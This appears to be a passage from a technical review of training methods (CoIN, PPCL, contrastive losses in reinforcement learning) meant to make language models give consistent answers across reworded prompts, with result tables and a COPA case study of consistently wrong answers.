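PPCL and CoIN both changed what they were designed to change, at least during training. Sadrieh investigated why these changes rarely made the models more robust on new tasks.

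For CoIN, Sadrieh took the average similarity between hidden states for the same question in different templates and subtracted the average similarity between hidden states for different questions. A large difference means the model groups prompts by question rather than by template. The table shows the results on the unseen tasks.

| Method and point of measurement | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
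|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoIN, after the prompt and correct answer | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| CoIN, after the prompt only | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled templates, after the prompt only | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

CoIN grouped the questions well only when the hidden state was taken after the correct answer. This is probably because matching training examples share an answer and contrasting ones don't, so the model can reduce the loss by representing the answer it has just received. In use, the model has only the prompt, and under that condition CoIN was little better than shuffling, or slightly worse.

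Sadrieh then removed the shortcut by applying the contrastive loss to the last token of the prompt, before the model had received the answer. As intended, this raised the difference after the prompt to 0.61 on both small models, even on new tasks. But the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama 1B and 4.4 points on Qwen 0.6B, and the variance stayed the same or rose slightly.

This is the most direct test of the proposal to make hidden states invariant across equivalent prompts. It shows that bringing the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together, relative to those of other prompts, is not enough to stabilise the answers. That fits the earlier finding that the effect of an internal change depends on its direction and the answer margin as well as its size. The test doesn't rule out the approach, since it covered only one contrastive loss on two small models, and the hidden states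 were still far from identical. A different loss might target the differences that affect the answer.

PPCL failed in a different way, because its consistency didn't carry over to new tasks. On familiar tasks and templates, it gave both Llama models the lowest divergence between first-token probabilities of any method. For Llama 1B, the divergence was 0.024, compared with 0.026 for ordinary training on all templates in each batch. On new tasks, PPCL's divergence rose to 0.088, higher than the 0.081 for ordinary training.

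PPCL's success on Llama 8B is also hard to attribute to the divergence term. PPCL had the lowest variance on that model, but its divergence on new tasks was 0.062, compared with 0.058 for ordinary training on the same kind of batch. Across methods, the average rank correlation between divergence and variance was 0.71 on familiar tasks but only 0.13 on new ones. A developer who monitored divergence on the training tasks would therefore learn little about how the model would handle new tasks.

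### Consistency in reinforcement learning

Developers often follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This can introduce a new dependence on prompt wording, which Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) call prompt overfitting in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*.

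Aissi and colleagues trained models as agents in two text-based games, one about navigating a small grid and the other about household tasks. At each step, the prompt gave the agent's goal, surroundings, possible actions and what it was carrying. The researchers wrote this information in four formats: separate lines, the same lines in a different order, tagged sections, and ordinary prose.

In the household game, two small Flan-T5 models succeeded at most 45% of the time before training. After reinforcement learning with one prompt format, their success rate rose above 90% in that format, but performance declined notably in the others. The agents had learned to rely partly on features of the prompt that were irrelevant to the game.

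To counter this, Aissi and colleagues added a contrastive loss to the reinforcement learning objective:

contrastive loss = max(d_same − d_other + 1, 0)

Here d_same is the squared distance between the hidden states for one situation in two formats, and d_other is the squared distance between the hidden states for two different situations. If d_same is 0.5 and d_other is 1, the loss is 0.5. If d_other rises to 1.5, the loss is zero and no longer pushes the two situations' states apart. Unlike CoIN, this method uses only the prompt, so the model can't reduce the loss by representing a correct answer it has already seen.

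Aissi and colleagues report that this significantly improved success with reworded prompts. As a further check, they wrote a fifth format with new section names and a different order. Their agents played the games they had trained on, while Sadrieh tested new tasks, so their positive result doesn't contradict Sadrieh's negative one. It suggests that developers who train an agent for one environment should vary the prompt format during reinforcement learning, or at least test other formats before releasing the agent.

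### Consistently wrong answers

All these methods can make a model give the same wrong answer to every wording. Sadrieh's thesis includes an example from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. The prompt says that a couple got engaged and asks which result is more likely, that they planned a wedding or that they took some time apart. After training with shuffled templates, Llama 1B chose the wedding with three of seven templates. After Prompt-TIES, it chose time apart with all seven.

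This was one of six COPA questions that Sadrieh examined by hand. The table shows how many of the seven templates led to the correct answer.

| Question | Shuffled | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the man get a parking ticket? | 4 | 5 |
| What blocked the view of the film? | 3 | 7 |
| What happened after the bride got cold feet? | 3 | 7 |
| What happened after a day at the pool? | 3 | 7 |
| What happened after the girl found a bug in her cereal? | 4 | 3 |
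| What happened after the couple got engaged? | 3 | 0 |
| Total correct, out of 42 | 20 | 29 |

Prompt-TIES did better overall, but Sadrieh chose these six questions because the shuffled model was most inconsistent on them. Almost any other model would look more consistent on questions chosen this way, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens.

The variance measure can't distinguish the good outcomes from the bad one. The engagement question's variance falls from 0.245 to zero, and the restricted measure excludes it. Either way, the average variance tends to fall, just as it does when a question becomes correct with every template.

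A developer can detect the problem by sorting the questions into Faghih and colleagues' reliable, brittle and absent categories before and after training. If training mostly moves questions from brittle to absent, it has made the model worse, even if its answers look consistent. Here all six questions were brittle after shuffled training. Prompt-TIES made three of them reliable and one absent, and left two brittle.

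PPCL and CoIN keep the answer loss, so the correct answer still guides training. Sadrieh also describes unsupervised methods that use the model's own predictions for one paraphrase as the training labels for another. These methods need no answer key, but they carry a greater risk of reinforcing errors, because if the model gets most wordings of a question wrong, the training could teach it to get the rest wrong too.

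A model could also become consistent by ignoring edits that should change the answer. CoIN's contrasting examples partly prevent this, because they teach the model to distinguish inputs that need different answers. But they replace the whole input, so they don't specifically teach the model to notice small edits, such as changing "safe" to "unsafe". A developer can include pairs of prompts that differ by such an edit in the training data and keep other pairs for testing.
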